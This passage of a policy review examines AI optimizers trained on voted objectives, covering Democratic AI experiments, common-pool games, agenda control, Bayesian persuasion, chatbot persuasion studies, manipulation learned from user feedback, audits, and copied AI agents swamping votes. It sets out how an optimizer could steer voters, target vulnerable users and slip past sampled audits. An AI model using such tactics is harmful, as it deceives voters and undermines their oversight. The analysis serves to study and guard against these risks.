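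A simple model learned from these votes which kinds of game people liked, and the AI adjusted its rule to produce more of them. The researchers repeated this cycle seven times with 1,656 people, which cost about 40,000 dollars. Over the cycles, the rule distinguished more and more sharply between the contributions it rewarded and those it punished. New players then preferred the final rule to a strong competing rule that the AI had never faced in training.

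This method removes some of the designers' assumptions about what voters want, but the AI still optimizes whatever wins votes.

### A shared pool that can run dry

In the investment game, a bad round has no lasting effect on the next round's coins. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a shared pool that people can use up, as they can a fishery. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, a manager offers units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. The returned units grow by 40 percent:

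next pool = min(200, pool − offers + 1.4 × returns)

A pool that reaches zero can't recover. In an example from the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), a manager offers 50 units to each of four players. Two players return nothing, one returns 14 and one returns 28. The 42 returned units grow to 58.8, which is all that is left for the next round.

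To keep the pool full, players have to return about 71 percent of what they receive. They can then keep 57 units between them in every round, or about 2,286 over the game's 40 rounds. If they all keep everything in the first round, they share 200 units and the game is over. But each player does better in the short run by keeping more and letting the others refill the pool.

The researchers first tested three simple managers. One divided the whole pool equally, one divided it in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and one averaged the two methods. All four players were still active at the end of only 5 percent of games with equal division, compared with 30 percent with the averaged method.

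Proportional offers sustained the pool to the end in 60 percent of games, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and could never rejoin. A single player was often left with the whole pool.

### An AI trained to maximize earnings

The AI manager also trained on imitation players, but its objective was the total number of units that players kept over the game. It had a memory, so its offers could depend on what had happened earlier.

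In the first experiment, with 40 groups per manager, players under the AI kept about 150 percent more than those under proportional offers, the best of the simple methods. The Gini coefficient of their earnings was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional offers. The AI's objective did not include equality, but equality helped keep several people returning units. About 65 percent of the AI's games lasted to the end, and more than half of those still had all four players.

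When the pool was low, the AI favoured players who were likely to refill it. It typically excluded those who kept too much for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. When the pool was large, it divided the units more equally. The researchers confirmed that pool size mattered by giving the AI false readings in simulations. When the reading was 90 percent below the pool's true size, the AI's offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional manager.

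In a later experiment, groups played three games in a row under either a retrained AI or proportional offers. This time, the researchers told the players under proportional offers that the pool would last if everyone kept no more than 29 percent. The groups under the AI still earned more in all three games, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third while the other groups' earnings fell. The advantage therefore did not depend on players being new to the game.

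### A simple rule distilled from the AI

The AI's policy was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues wrote a formula that copied its main features. Each offer is a mixture of an equal share and a share proportional to what the player returned in the previous round. The weight on the equal share is

w = (pool / 200)²².

The exponent makes w fall quickly as the pool shrinks, from 1 when the pool is full to 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180. A player who returned nothing in the previous round is offered 50 units from a full pool, 15 when the pool is at 190 and 4 when it is at 180. At 150, the offer is less than a tenth of a unit, which effectively excludes the player.

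The formula therefore excludes people while the pool is recovering and readmits them once it is nearly full. The researchers chose the exponent by testing many values on imitation players. When the rule readmitted people earlier, their offers were too small for them to participate usefully in the game.

In a second experiment with new players, the simple rule and the AI produced similar total earnings, both higher than under proportional offers. The simple rule also divided the earnings more equally than the AI did. Once people had learned a good strategy from the AI, they could apply it without the AI.

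*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations in which players share several connected pools. Rules that adapted to the state of the pools did better than fixed ones. The paper recommends judging such systems both by total performance and by whether people can understand and inspect their principles.

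### Higher earnings but less approval

For the third experiment, Koster and colleagues retrained the AI on much more human data and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. This time, the AI's groups earned more, but earnings were more equal in the simple rule's groups. Players in those groups also rated their manager as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play with it again.

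These preferences come from questionnaires, not a vote. Each group had played under only one of the two managers, so nobody compared them directly. The researchers also deliberately described the managers differently. They told players under the simple rule how it changed with the size of the pool, but told players under the AI only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. This probably accounts for some of the difference in how well people understood the managers.

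In the preprint, Koster and colleagues show that the AI sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the simple rule did much less often. This may be another reason the AI seemed less fair, since someone who contributes and is then shut out has an obvious complaint, even if the exclusion raises the group's total. The researchers did not test whether these exclusions caused the lower ratings.

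### What it matters whether an AI maximizes votes or earnings

An optimizer scored on total earnings would choose the retrained AI's policy over the simple rule. If people vote the way they answered the questionnaires, an optimizer scored on votes would choose the simple rule instead.

Neither study had people vote on the objective itself. In the common-pool game, the researchers chose total earnings as the goal. They also ran simulations that penalized the AI for inequality, and found that a larger penalty made earnings more equal but lowered the total. They set the penalty to zero in the experiments with people. The proposal would put value judgments like the size of this penalty to a vote.

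To test this directly, researchers could let groups vote on the penalty, train an AI on the winning objective and ask people whether they got what they had voted for. The ballot might still leave out something important, because the players appeared to value a rule they could understand, which neither total earnings nor the Gini coefficient measures.

Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) studied voting without an optimizer in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*. Groups of five voted in every round on whether a common fund should favour high contributors, favour low contributors or pay everyone equally. When voting was free, players mostly chose to favour high contributors, and they contributed an average of 6.99 out of 10 units, compared with 3.88 in groups that always shared equally and had no vote.

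The experiment doesn't show whether the vote itself helped or only the rule it produced, because no group had the same rule imposed on it. But it suggests a useful comparison that neither DeepMind study made, between an AI's rule and one that the players choose for themselves.

It also shows how easily people can drop out of repeated voting. When a vote cost 1 unit, people abstained 27 percent of the time and average contributions fell to 6.44. When it cost 3 units, they abstained 40 percent of the time and contributions fell to 5.12. At the higher price, abstainers did better than voters in the same group because they benefited from the rule without paying to support it. A community that votes on its objective every year would have to keep voting quick and easy, or a small group might end up choosing the objective.

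### Majority rule and "AI government"

An AI that maximizes votes has an incentive to serve the majority at the minority's expense. This danger, which political theorists call the tyranny of the majority, also arises when the voters are AI agents. Koster and colleagues acknowledge it but argue that it is less serious in their game, because the minority is the player who starts with the most. They add that designers could build protections for minorities into the AI's objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy.

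Their results also suggest that the rich player was fairly safe partly because the majority needed that player's money. The rule trained on rational players neglected the rich player and lost votes because that player stopped contributing. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as people too ill to work, would not have this protection.

Adding protections to the objective could help, but someone would have to decide whom to protect and how strongly. This would bring back the value judgments that training on votes was meant to avoid, and a community would need a fair way to make them.

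The researchers also deny that their results support "AI government", in which AI makes policy without human intervention. They describe Democratic AI as a research method and "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". The AI would help develop policies, and elected representatives would decide whether to carry them out. People would lack this final check if an optimizer's rules took effect automatically once voters had chosen the goal. The experiments therefore support using AI to draft rules more than they support allowing it to impose them.

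Many of the same researchers later reviewed the field in *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025). They write that simple majority voting can shut out people with legitimate minority views, and that training on votes is a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They describe the research as mostly at the proof-of-concept stage and note that those working on it do not consider AI-designed rules ready for real use.

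They also raise a problem that the lottery vote does not solve. People who know that an AI will learn from their behaviour may change how they play or vote to influence its future rules. The lottery gives players no reason to lie when they choose between two finished rules, but a rich player could still refuse to contribute during training whenever the payout seemed low, and so teach the AI to offer rich players more.

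## How the optimizer can influence the vote

The optimizer can also influence the voters. An optimizer scored over several voting rounds gains if voters choose objectives that are easy to score well on, and it has several ways to affect their choice.

In the economy with three workers, mean welfare can reach 2.33, but the worst-off worker's utility can reach only 1.31. If the optimizer's total is the sum of its scores in all rounds, it gains about 1 each time voters pick mean welfare over the worst-off worker's utility.

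Suppose the worst-off objective wins because the best-paid worker supports it out of conviction. Over two rounds, the optimizer could set the best tax, 44 percent, both times and score 2.61 in total. If it instead started with a tax of 80 percent, the worst-off worker would be left with 0.77, and the best-paid worker might conclude that redistribution doesn't work and switch to supporting mean welfare. The optimizer would then score 0.77 in the first round and 2.33 in the second, for a total of 3.10. Nobody has to program the optimizer to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever raises the total score, and here starting with the 80 percent tax raises it.

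Dividing each score by the highest one possible would put both objectives on the same scale, but one could still be harder to achieve than the other. For example, if a cap slows tax changes, an optimizer that starts from no tax can reach a perfect score for mean welfare immediately but needs several rounds to reach a perfect score for the worst-off worker. The community would also need to know the highest possible scores, and would probably have to get them from the optimizer.

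Rewarding improvement creates a different problem. Zhang and colleagues reward the optimizer in their apple-picking game for the change in the value of its current objective. In the three-worker economy, an optimizer rewarded this way would gain nothing more after it found the best tax, unless voters changed their minds. If voters alternated between the two objectives, the optimizer would gain 0.81 each time it raised the tax to 44 percent and 0.45 each time it abolished the tax.

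### Scoring one round at a time

The simplest safeguard is to score the optimizer only on the current round, as Zhang and colleagues propose, so that the next vote doesn't affect its score. *MONA* (2025) proves a version of this for AI agents. A reinforcement learner trained on a single step at a time has an incentive to control only the current state and reward, rather than every later state and reward as an ordinary one does.

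Even an optimizer that plans only one round ahead gains by influencing voters if it publishes forecasts before the vote and its score depends on which objective wins. An AI trained to win votes, like the one in the Democratic AI experiments, has a reason to influence voters however short its horizon is.

Someone also has to judge the long-term effects that a short-term score leaves out, such as what happens to the fish stock. In *MONA*, an overseer approves or disapproves of each action based on its expected long-term effects, and this approval counts towards the agent's reward. The agent then has an incentive to convince the overseer that its actions will turn out well.

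*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), an earlier study, found that short-term scoring can fail even without an overseer. It examined algorithms that change their own inputs, such as a news recommender that drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its current reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1, so a learner trained only on the current reward should never cooperate.

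Simple learners passed this test. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better because they benefited from their own earlier choices, so cooperation spread. A government that tried out twenty optimizers and renewed the contracts of the best performers would be running a similar outer loop. It could select optimizers that make the next electorate easier to satisfy, even though each optimizer's score covered only a single round.

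Without any outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method, failed in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the rewards from earlier cooperation.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next to arrive. This nearly eliminated the problem in most of the simple tests but did not work well in a simulation of news recommendations. Governments could similarly rotate optimizers between towns, but each would have less time to learn about its town, and rotation would achieve little if one optimizer served every town and its owner added up the scores. The researchers built opportunities for influence into these small simulations, so the results show that the failure is possible but not how common it would be.

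*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove the incentive. A short horizon rules out slow forms of influence and gives other forms less time to increase reward, but it makes the optimizer ignore long-term harm. Clickbait raises clicks today and erodes trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it.

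Long horizons have the opposite weakness. Carroll and colleagues consider an AI that can permanently change a person's preferences. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change, then with a long enough horizon the best policy is always to make it. The three-worker economy resembles this case if voters who give up on redistribution never return to it. Even if the first round left the worst-off worker with nothing, later gains would make up for that loss within two more rounds.

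### Deciding what goes on the ballot

Whoever chooses the objectives that people vote on can influence the result through that choice, which is called agenda control. An optimizer that can calculate the effects of each objective is an obvious candidate for the job, and would gain this control if it were chosen.

In Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's 1978 setter model, a drafter makes one proposal, and a fallback takes effect if voters reject it. Voters can choose only between these two, even if they would prefer a third option. The drafter can therefore pick its favourite among the proposals that a majority prefers to the fallback.

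Suppose the fallback is mean welfare, which means no tax. The drafter proposes an objective that gives a weight of m to mean welfare and the rest to the worst-off worker. The optimizer would then set a tax of

t = 11(1 − m) / (25 − 11m).

The middle worker, with wage 2, has a utility of 2 + (2/3)t − (8/3)t². This equals 2 without a tax, peaks at a tax of 12.5 percent and returns to 2 at 25 percent. The lowest-paid worker also gains from any tax between 0 and 25 percent, so any proposal that leads to a tax in that range wins 2 to 1. These proposals are the blends that put more than about 58 percent of the weight on mean welfare.

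A drafter who favours redistribution can propose a 60 percent weight on mean welfare and get a tax of about 24 percent, while one who opposes it can propose 95 percent and get a tax of about 4 percent. The middle worker votes yes either way. An optimizer scored on the blend would select the 95 percent weight, because more weight on mean welfare raises the highest score it can reach.

The drafter's power depends on the fallback:

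| Tax under the fallback | Taxes the drafter can obtain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 25 percent |
| 12.5 percent | 12.5 percent only |
| 20 percent | 5 to 20 percent |
| 44 percent | 0 to 44 percent |

The drafter has no power if the fallback is the middle worker's favourite tax, and gains power as the fallback gets worse for that worker. If the fallback is the current rule, an optimizer can prepare for a vote by setting a tax that the middle worker dislikes. After a round with a 44 percent tax, it could propose pure mean welfare and win the vote.

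With three or more goals, a drafter who can call several votes in a row may be able to go much further. Suppose three anglers each want as much weight as possible on a different goal for walleye:

| Vote | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Total-catch and steady-catch anglers |
| Second | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Steady-catch and trophy anglers |
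| Third | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | Total-catch and trophy anglers |

Each proposal increases the weight on two anglers' favourite goals. After three votes, trophy fish have 90 percent of the weight, although two of the three anglers would prefer the original weights.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when options differ in at least two dimensions and voters prefer those closest to their ideal, a chain of majority votes can normally lead from any option to any other. The exception is when some option beats or ties every other.

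The theorem assumes that people judge each proposal without thinking ahead. If the steady-catch angler foresaw the third vote, they could stop the sequence by rejecting the second proposal. The drafter also has to predict votes correctly, and the imitation players in the Democratic AI experiments predicted them poorly. Both models prove what a well-informed drafter could do with idealized voters, but it is an inference that an AI optimizer would learn to do it.

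One safeguard is to give the drafting to a separate body, such as an elected council or a randomly selected panel of citizens. That body would have the drafter's power and would still need the optimizer to calculate the tax that follows from each weight. Voters could also propose objectives by petition. In the three-worker economy, someone could propose the blend that leads to a 12.5 percent tax, which would beat every rival. But an open list again allows near-copies, which can change the winner of a Borda count. Taking the median of everyone's preferred weight needs no drafter, but it works reliably only when there is a single weight.

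The community could also set a fallback that the optimizer can't change, such as the result of an earlier median vote. But a fixed fallback can become outdated. A fishing quota from five years ago might be disastrous after the stock has shrunk, and voters would then accept almost any proposal to avoid it.

### Forecasts designed to persuade

Even voters who can choose freely among objectives need forecasts of each one's consequences, and the optimizer may be their only source. It can influence their votes without reporting anything false, by choosing what to test and how precisely.

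Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this kind of influence in 2011 under the name Bayesian persuasion. Suppose voters think there is a 30 percent chance that the trophy objective would be good for the lake, and will support it if they think the chance is at least 50 percent. If the forecast were perfectly accurate, the objective would win 30 percent of the time.

The optimizer instead runs a cruder simulation, which always approves the objective if it is good for the lake and approves it three times in seven if it is bad. The chance of approval is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60 percent. Half of the approvals are correct, which is just enough for voters to follow them, so the objective wins twice as often. Publishing the method wouldn't help, because the voters in this example already know exactly how the simulation works.

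*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a planner even less freedom. In its model, people decide one after another whether to do something, such as buy a new car. Each person receives a private signal about whether the car is good and sees what everyone before them decided. The planner can only choose how accurate each signal is, and everyone knows the accuracy.

A planner that aims to get people to buy a car regardless of its quality does best by making their signals about the car less accurate once opinion favours buying. People then ignore their own signals and copy others, so evidence that the car is bad stops spreading. When the car was bad, such planners reduced people's welfare by 40 to 50 percent, while a planner that aimed to help people decide correctly raised it.

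A language model in the planner's role came up with a similar strategy, and its choices were within 10 percent of the mathematical optimum for most states of opinion. However, the buyers were language models or idealized reasoners, and the researchers gave the planner its goal. The simulations show that a language model can work out how to steer a crowd through accuracy alone. It is not known whether real voters who follow opinion polls would react the same way.

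An independent forecaster would remove the advantage in the trophy example. If it published an accurate simulation, the objective would win only when it was good for the lake. But a second model costs money, and forecasters that rely on the same data may make the same mistakes. Conflicting forecasts could also leave voters unsure which to believe.

The community could pay forecasters according to their accuracy, much as Hanson's markets do. But only the winning objective takes effect, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. A forecaster could help defeat an objective by exaggerating its dangers and never be proved wrong.

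### Persuading voters in conversation

An optimizer that explains its forecasts in conversation can also argue for an objective. Two large studies from late 2025 measured how much chatbots can change political opinions.

The first study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with people in the UK. On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at first.

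Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. The number of factual claims mattered much more, but 29.7 percent of claims in the most persuasive versions were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent on average. Telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

In the second study, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned people to chatbots that argued for opposing sides of real votes. Support differed between the two groups by these amounts:

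| Vote | Difference on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election | 10.0 |
| Polish presidential election | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts measure on psychedelic drugs, people without extreme views | 22.7 |

Each difference combines the effects of two chatbots persuading in opposite directions. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. A vote on how much weight equality deserves would probably resemble the Massachusetts measure more than a presidential election, since few people have firm views on it. But the Massachusetts figure comes from only 193 people.

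A shift of ten points in the ballots could change a tax considerably. Suppose the three workers vote on the weight of the worst-off worker, and persuasion lowers every ballot by 0.1 except the one already at 0. The tax falls from 24 to 20 percent if the community uses the average ballot, and from 12.5 to 6 percent if it uses the median. The median protects against exaggerated ballots, but it makes the voters in the middle a more valuable target for persuasion.

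*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger *Science* study also found that tailoring adds little, but it found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than written messages.

AI is now more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. AI moved participants' opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

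After five to ten months, however, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. A single conversation in spring would therefore matter little in an autumn vote. An optimizer that people consult throughout the year could keep renewing its influence, but these experiments did not test this.

Persuasion can also affect who takes part. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

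Suppose 55 of 100 people favour the worst-off objective and 45 favour mean welfare. With 60 percent turnout on both sides, the worst-off objective wins by 33 votes to 27. If the optimizer could raise turnout among supporters of mean welfare by 19.7 points, mean welfare would win by 36 to 33 without anyone changing their mind. But voting may be harder to encourage than signing a petition. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, talking to a chatbot on their own side raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by only 2 to 3 points, partly because many participants were already certain to vote. An increase that small would not change the result in this example.

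In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) shows that a model can also learn to manipulate people without being told to. Language models trained to get positive feedback from simulated users reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target those users and behave properly with everyone else. An optimizer that talks to voters and gains from their choices would have a similar incentive, although nobody in these studies trained one on real votes.

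Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to require disclosure when people are talking to an AI, transparency about what developers trained it to do, and limits on political outreach. Disclosure alone would probably not be enough, because participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them and it still did (Nature Asia, 2025).

Slowing the AI down removes its advantage over people but leaves most of its influence. In the debater study, AI limited to human speed and message length was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching, but those debaters still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. The limit also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, so voters would learn less.

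A stricter rule would stop the optimizer from discussing objectives with voters at all. Voters could then no longer question the system that models the trade-offs best, and they might turn to other chatbots whose owners also have a stake in the result.

### Changing what people want and who votes

The optimizer's rules can affect later votes even if it never communicates with voters. Suppose 45 anglers vote for total catch, 35 for a steady catch and 20 for trophy fish, and the objective with the most votes wins. One closed season might lead 11 of the total-catch anglers to give up their licences, and steady catch would then win the next vote by 35 to 34. An optimizer that adds up raw scores over many rounds would gain from this change, because scores for steadiness run higher than those for total catch.

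Krueger and colleagues modelled both kinds of change in their news simulation. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked their recommendations became less likely to return. Adding the outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, so the recommender was partly making its own task easier. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent. A weak optimizer might therefore seem harmless in tests, while a stronger one with the same opportunity to influence users learned to use it.

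It is hard to write an objective that handles changing preferences well. Carroll and colleagues compared eight approaches and found a serious weakness in each. Five of them show the range:

| Preferences that the AI serves | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Those people hold at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| Those they hold at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the AI's influence |
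| Those they held at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Those they would have held without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views |
| All those they could come to hold | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

Repeated voting resembles the first approach, since each round's voters choose the standard for that round. Voting only once would resemble the third. It would remove the optimizer's incentive to influence later votes, but it would also leave the community stuck with an objective that people might come to regret.

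Zhang and colleagues hide people's values from the optimizer and do not let it alter them directly. This makes it harder for the optimizer to target particular voters, but it still sets rules that change people's lives, which may in turn change their values. The proposed cap on rule changes would prevent some shocks, such as a sudden closure of the lake, but the optimizer could still move toward closure gradually.

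*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far an AI may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total over a longer period. The single-step limit is not enough on its own, because a limit of 2 points per round would still allow a shift of 20 points in ten rounds. The proposal measures each shift against a baseline, such as how preferences would have developed with minimal intervention by the AI.

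Nobody can observe that baseline directly. A community could compare itself with a similar town that has no optimizer, but the towns might differ for other reasons. The community would also have to survey people's values regularly, which costs money and reduces people's privacy. And the cap would apply to good influence too. If an honest report on falling fish stocks changed many minds at once, it could use up the whole allowance.

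Krueger and colleagues draw a related distinction between an AI with no reason to change people's preferences and one with a reason to keep them as they are. A badly designed cap could create the second kind, which might resist changes that come from good arguments between citizens.

### Audits

An auditor could look for influence on the vote by running the optimizer twice in simulation, once with the next vote open and once with its result fixed in advance. If the optimizer chose different rules in the two runs, the auditor would have a reason to investigate, though some differences would be innocent. For example, an optimizer might conserve more fish when the vote was open because it was unsure what the next voters would want.

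Such a test requires full access to the optimizer and a realistic model of how voters respond. If the simulated anglers never give up their licences, the auditor won't discover that the optimizer gains when they do. The auditor should also repeat the test after each upgrade and apply it to the whole procedure for selecting optimizers, since Krueger and colleagues' outer loop changed the behaviour of learners that had passed when tested alone.

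Conversations with voters need a separate check, and a small sample could easily miss manipulation. If an optimizer manipulated only 2 percent of voters, as the models in Williams and Carroll's study learned to do, a random sample of 50 voters would have a 36 percent chance of including none of them. With 150 voters, the chance falls to about 5 percent, but the auditors would still have to recognize the manipulation when they read it.

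## When AI agents are among the voters

An AI agent with a ballot can affect a vote without having to change anyone's mind, unlike a chatbot. Social Environment Design, by Zhang and colleagues, lets "human or AI players" vote on the objective and treats both the same way.

The meaning of an AI voter's ballot depends on whose preferences it expresses. An agent may vote as a proxy on behalf of a particular person, such as an angler who has no time to read about walleye, and a good proxy votes as that person would. In a simulation, an agent may play an invented person so that researchers can study elections cheaply, in which case it should behave as real people do. An agent may also vote on its own behalf, on the grounds that it has interests of its own, but the community first has to decide whether such an agent should have a vote at all.

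### Elections in the LLM Economist

The LLM Economist (Karten and colleagues) is a simulation in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, plays up to 100 workers and the planner that taxes them. Each worker has a skill level based on US census data and chooses how many hours to work. Each also has a persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success, or a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. In one version, the model also judges whether each worker's persona would be satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfaction lowers that worker's utility.

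A tax year lasts 128 steps because workers need about 120 steps to adapt to a new schedule. With an 8-step year, the planner reached 62 percent of the best possible welfare, compared with 90 percent with the 128-step year. In the version with elections, workers vote after reading each candidate's reasoning and proposed taxes.

In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other as planner, though nobody had programmed them to form an alliance. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 percent lower. But workers can also differ in skill, so the researchers would need to repeat the run under a neutral planner to find out how much of the gap came from the elections.

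In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Each new planner reset the taxes, so welfare jumped after a good tax schedule and drifted after a bad one. This turnover can help find better taxes, but real people would have to live through the bad years.

One candidate's published reasoning lays out a strategy for winning votes. The candidate expected lower rates in the middle brackets and a larger research rebate to win over founders, and teachers to accept a small rise at the very top. The plan would protect the candidate's own business while "sounding fair to the median voter". Every planner is supposed to maximize the welfare of all workers, but this candidate also considered its own interests and its chances of election. It promised a payroll tax credit, which it could not have delivered because planners in the simulation can only change the rates in fixed brackets.

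The paper's abstract overstates the results. It says that the planner improves on the Saez tax, the standard baseline, and that voting adds to the gains. In the tests with a fixed planner, however, the Saez tax did better with both three and seven tax brackets. With seven, it raised welfare by 114 percent over the US schedule, compared with 93 percent for the AI planner.

The baseline was unusually strong because the researchers found the Saez schedules by starting from the AI's own solution and improving it. That makes the AI's result more respectable, but it doesn't support what the abstract claims. The claim about voting rests on the single run with 100 workers.

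The experiment also provides little evidence about voting on objectives, because every planner has the same objective. It can't show how people would vote either. Even the imitation players in the Democratic AI experiments, which had learned from real games, predicted real votes poorly.

### What copies do to a vote

Unlike a human voter, an AI agent can be copied, so anyone who runs one can run a hundred. This is a problem even for the median rule, which gives voters no reason to exaggerate their preferences, because the extra votes can still move the median.

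Suppose a community votes on how much weight equality should get, and the median ballot wins. There are h human ballots, and a identical agents all vote for the highest weight. The median is the ballot halfway up the combined list of h + a ballots. Since the agents are all at the top, this is the human ballot in position (h + a)/2. As a fraction of the way up the human ballots, its position is

(h + a) / (2h).

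Without agents, the fraction is one half, the ordinary median. The table also shows the average ballot, assuming that the human ballots are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agents all vote for 1:

| Agents per 100 human voters | Human percentile that the median reaches | Average ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 0.50 |
| 20 | 60th | 0.58 |
| 50 | 75th | 0.67 |
| 80 | 90th | 0.72 |
| 100 | 100th | 0.75 |

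With 101 agents, the median is the agents' own ballot, whatever the 100 people want. The agents never fully control the average, but they can move it further than the median when people broadly agree. If the human ballots all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, 20 agents move the median only to 0.52 but the average to 0.58.

The agents don't need extreme views to have this effect. Twenty agents that voted for any weight above the 60th percentile would move the median just as far, because the median depends only on how many ballots lie on each side of it. Lower turnout among people also reduces the number of agents needed for a majority. If only 40 of the 100 people vote, 41 agents are enough.

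In the economy with three workers, the median vote on the tax is 12.5 percent. If the lowest-paid worker adds two agents that vote for 44 percent, three of the five votes are for that rate and it wins. The best-paid worker can then add two agents that vote for no tax, which brings the median back to 12.5 percent. Both workers can keep adding agents until one runs out of money for computing.

### Voting rules that resist extra ballots

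Computer scientists began to study this problem when people could already open several email accounts and vote from each. They call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting extra ballots under other names. This is stricter than being strategy-proof. For example, a majority vote between two options is strategy-proof but not false-name-proof.

Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, showed which versions of the median rule are false-name-proof. They considered rules that don't use chance, treat all voters alike, and never choose an outcome that everyone would want to change in the same direction. If preferences are single-peaked, the only false-name-proof rules of this kind use a preset point. The point wins if there are ballots on both sides of it, and otherwise the ballot closest to it wins.

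Suppose the three workers adopt such a rule with a preset tax of 20 percent. Their ballots of 0, 12.5 and 44 percent fall on both sides of 20, so the tax stays there, and adding copies can't change it. If the lowest-paid worker moved away, the tax would fall to 12.5 percent. But even in a country of millions, one person who wants a lower tax and one who wants a higher tax are enough to keep it at the preset point, so whoever chose that point holds most of the power.

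The result is even worse when people choose from a list of options. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer considered rules that treat all options alike, never leave a voter better off staying home, and give no one a reason to cast extra ballots. Every such rule either picks an option at random or draws two at random and compares them. If all voters prefer the same option in that pair, it wins. Otherwise, a coin flip decides. With two options, a vote of 100 to 1 can therefore lead to a coin flip.

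A community might instead vote on which goals to include in the objective. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) describes a result for votes like this, where people choose a set of items. If the rule is also strategy-proof and allows every possible set, each item must require either one vote or unanimous support to be included. Depending on which the rule requires, a single angler could add trophy fish to the objective or keep them out.

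These results assume that extra ballots are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, asked what happens if each extra ballot costs something. They measured the cost, c, as a fraction of what winning is worth to a voter. The best rule for two options gives the leading option a chance of

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1, and lets an option with unanimous support win outright. One more ballot raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it's never worth more than it costs. In a large population, close results are rare, so the majority almost always gets its way.

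Cheap AI agents weaken this solution. Suppose a vote's result is worth 10,000 dollars to a fishing company, and a convincing extra voter costs 1 dollar. Then c is 0.0001, and an option needs a lead of 5,000 votes to be sure of winning. In a town with 4,000 voters, an option that led by 3,000 votes to 1,000 would have only a 70 percent chance of winning.

Groups that share costs are even harder to deter. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also resists such groups, but it barely responds to the vote. With c at 0.1, a 600 to 400 vote gives the majority about a 54 percent chance of winning. If each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of favouring a given option, this rule picks the less popular option at least 40 percent of the time in very large populations. No counting method in these studies both follows the majority and resists cheap copies, so a community that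 wants majority rule has to check who is voting.

### How well language models vote for people

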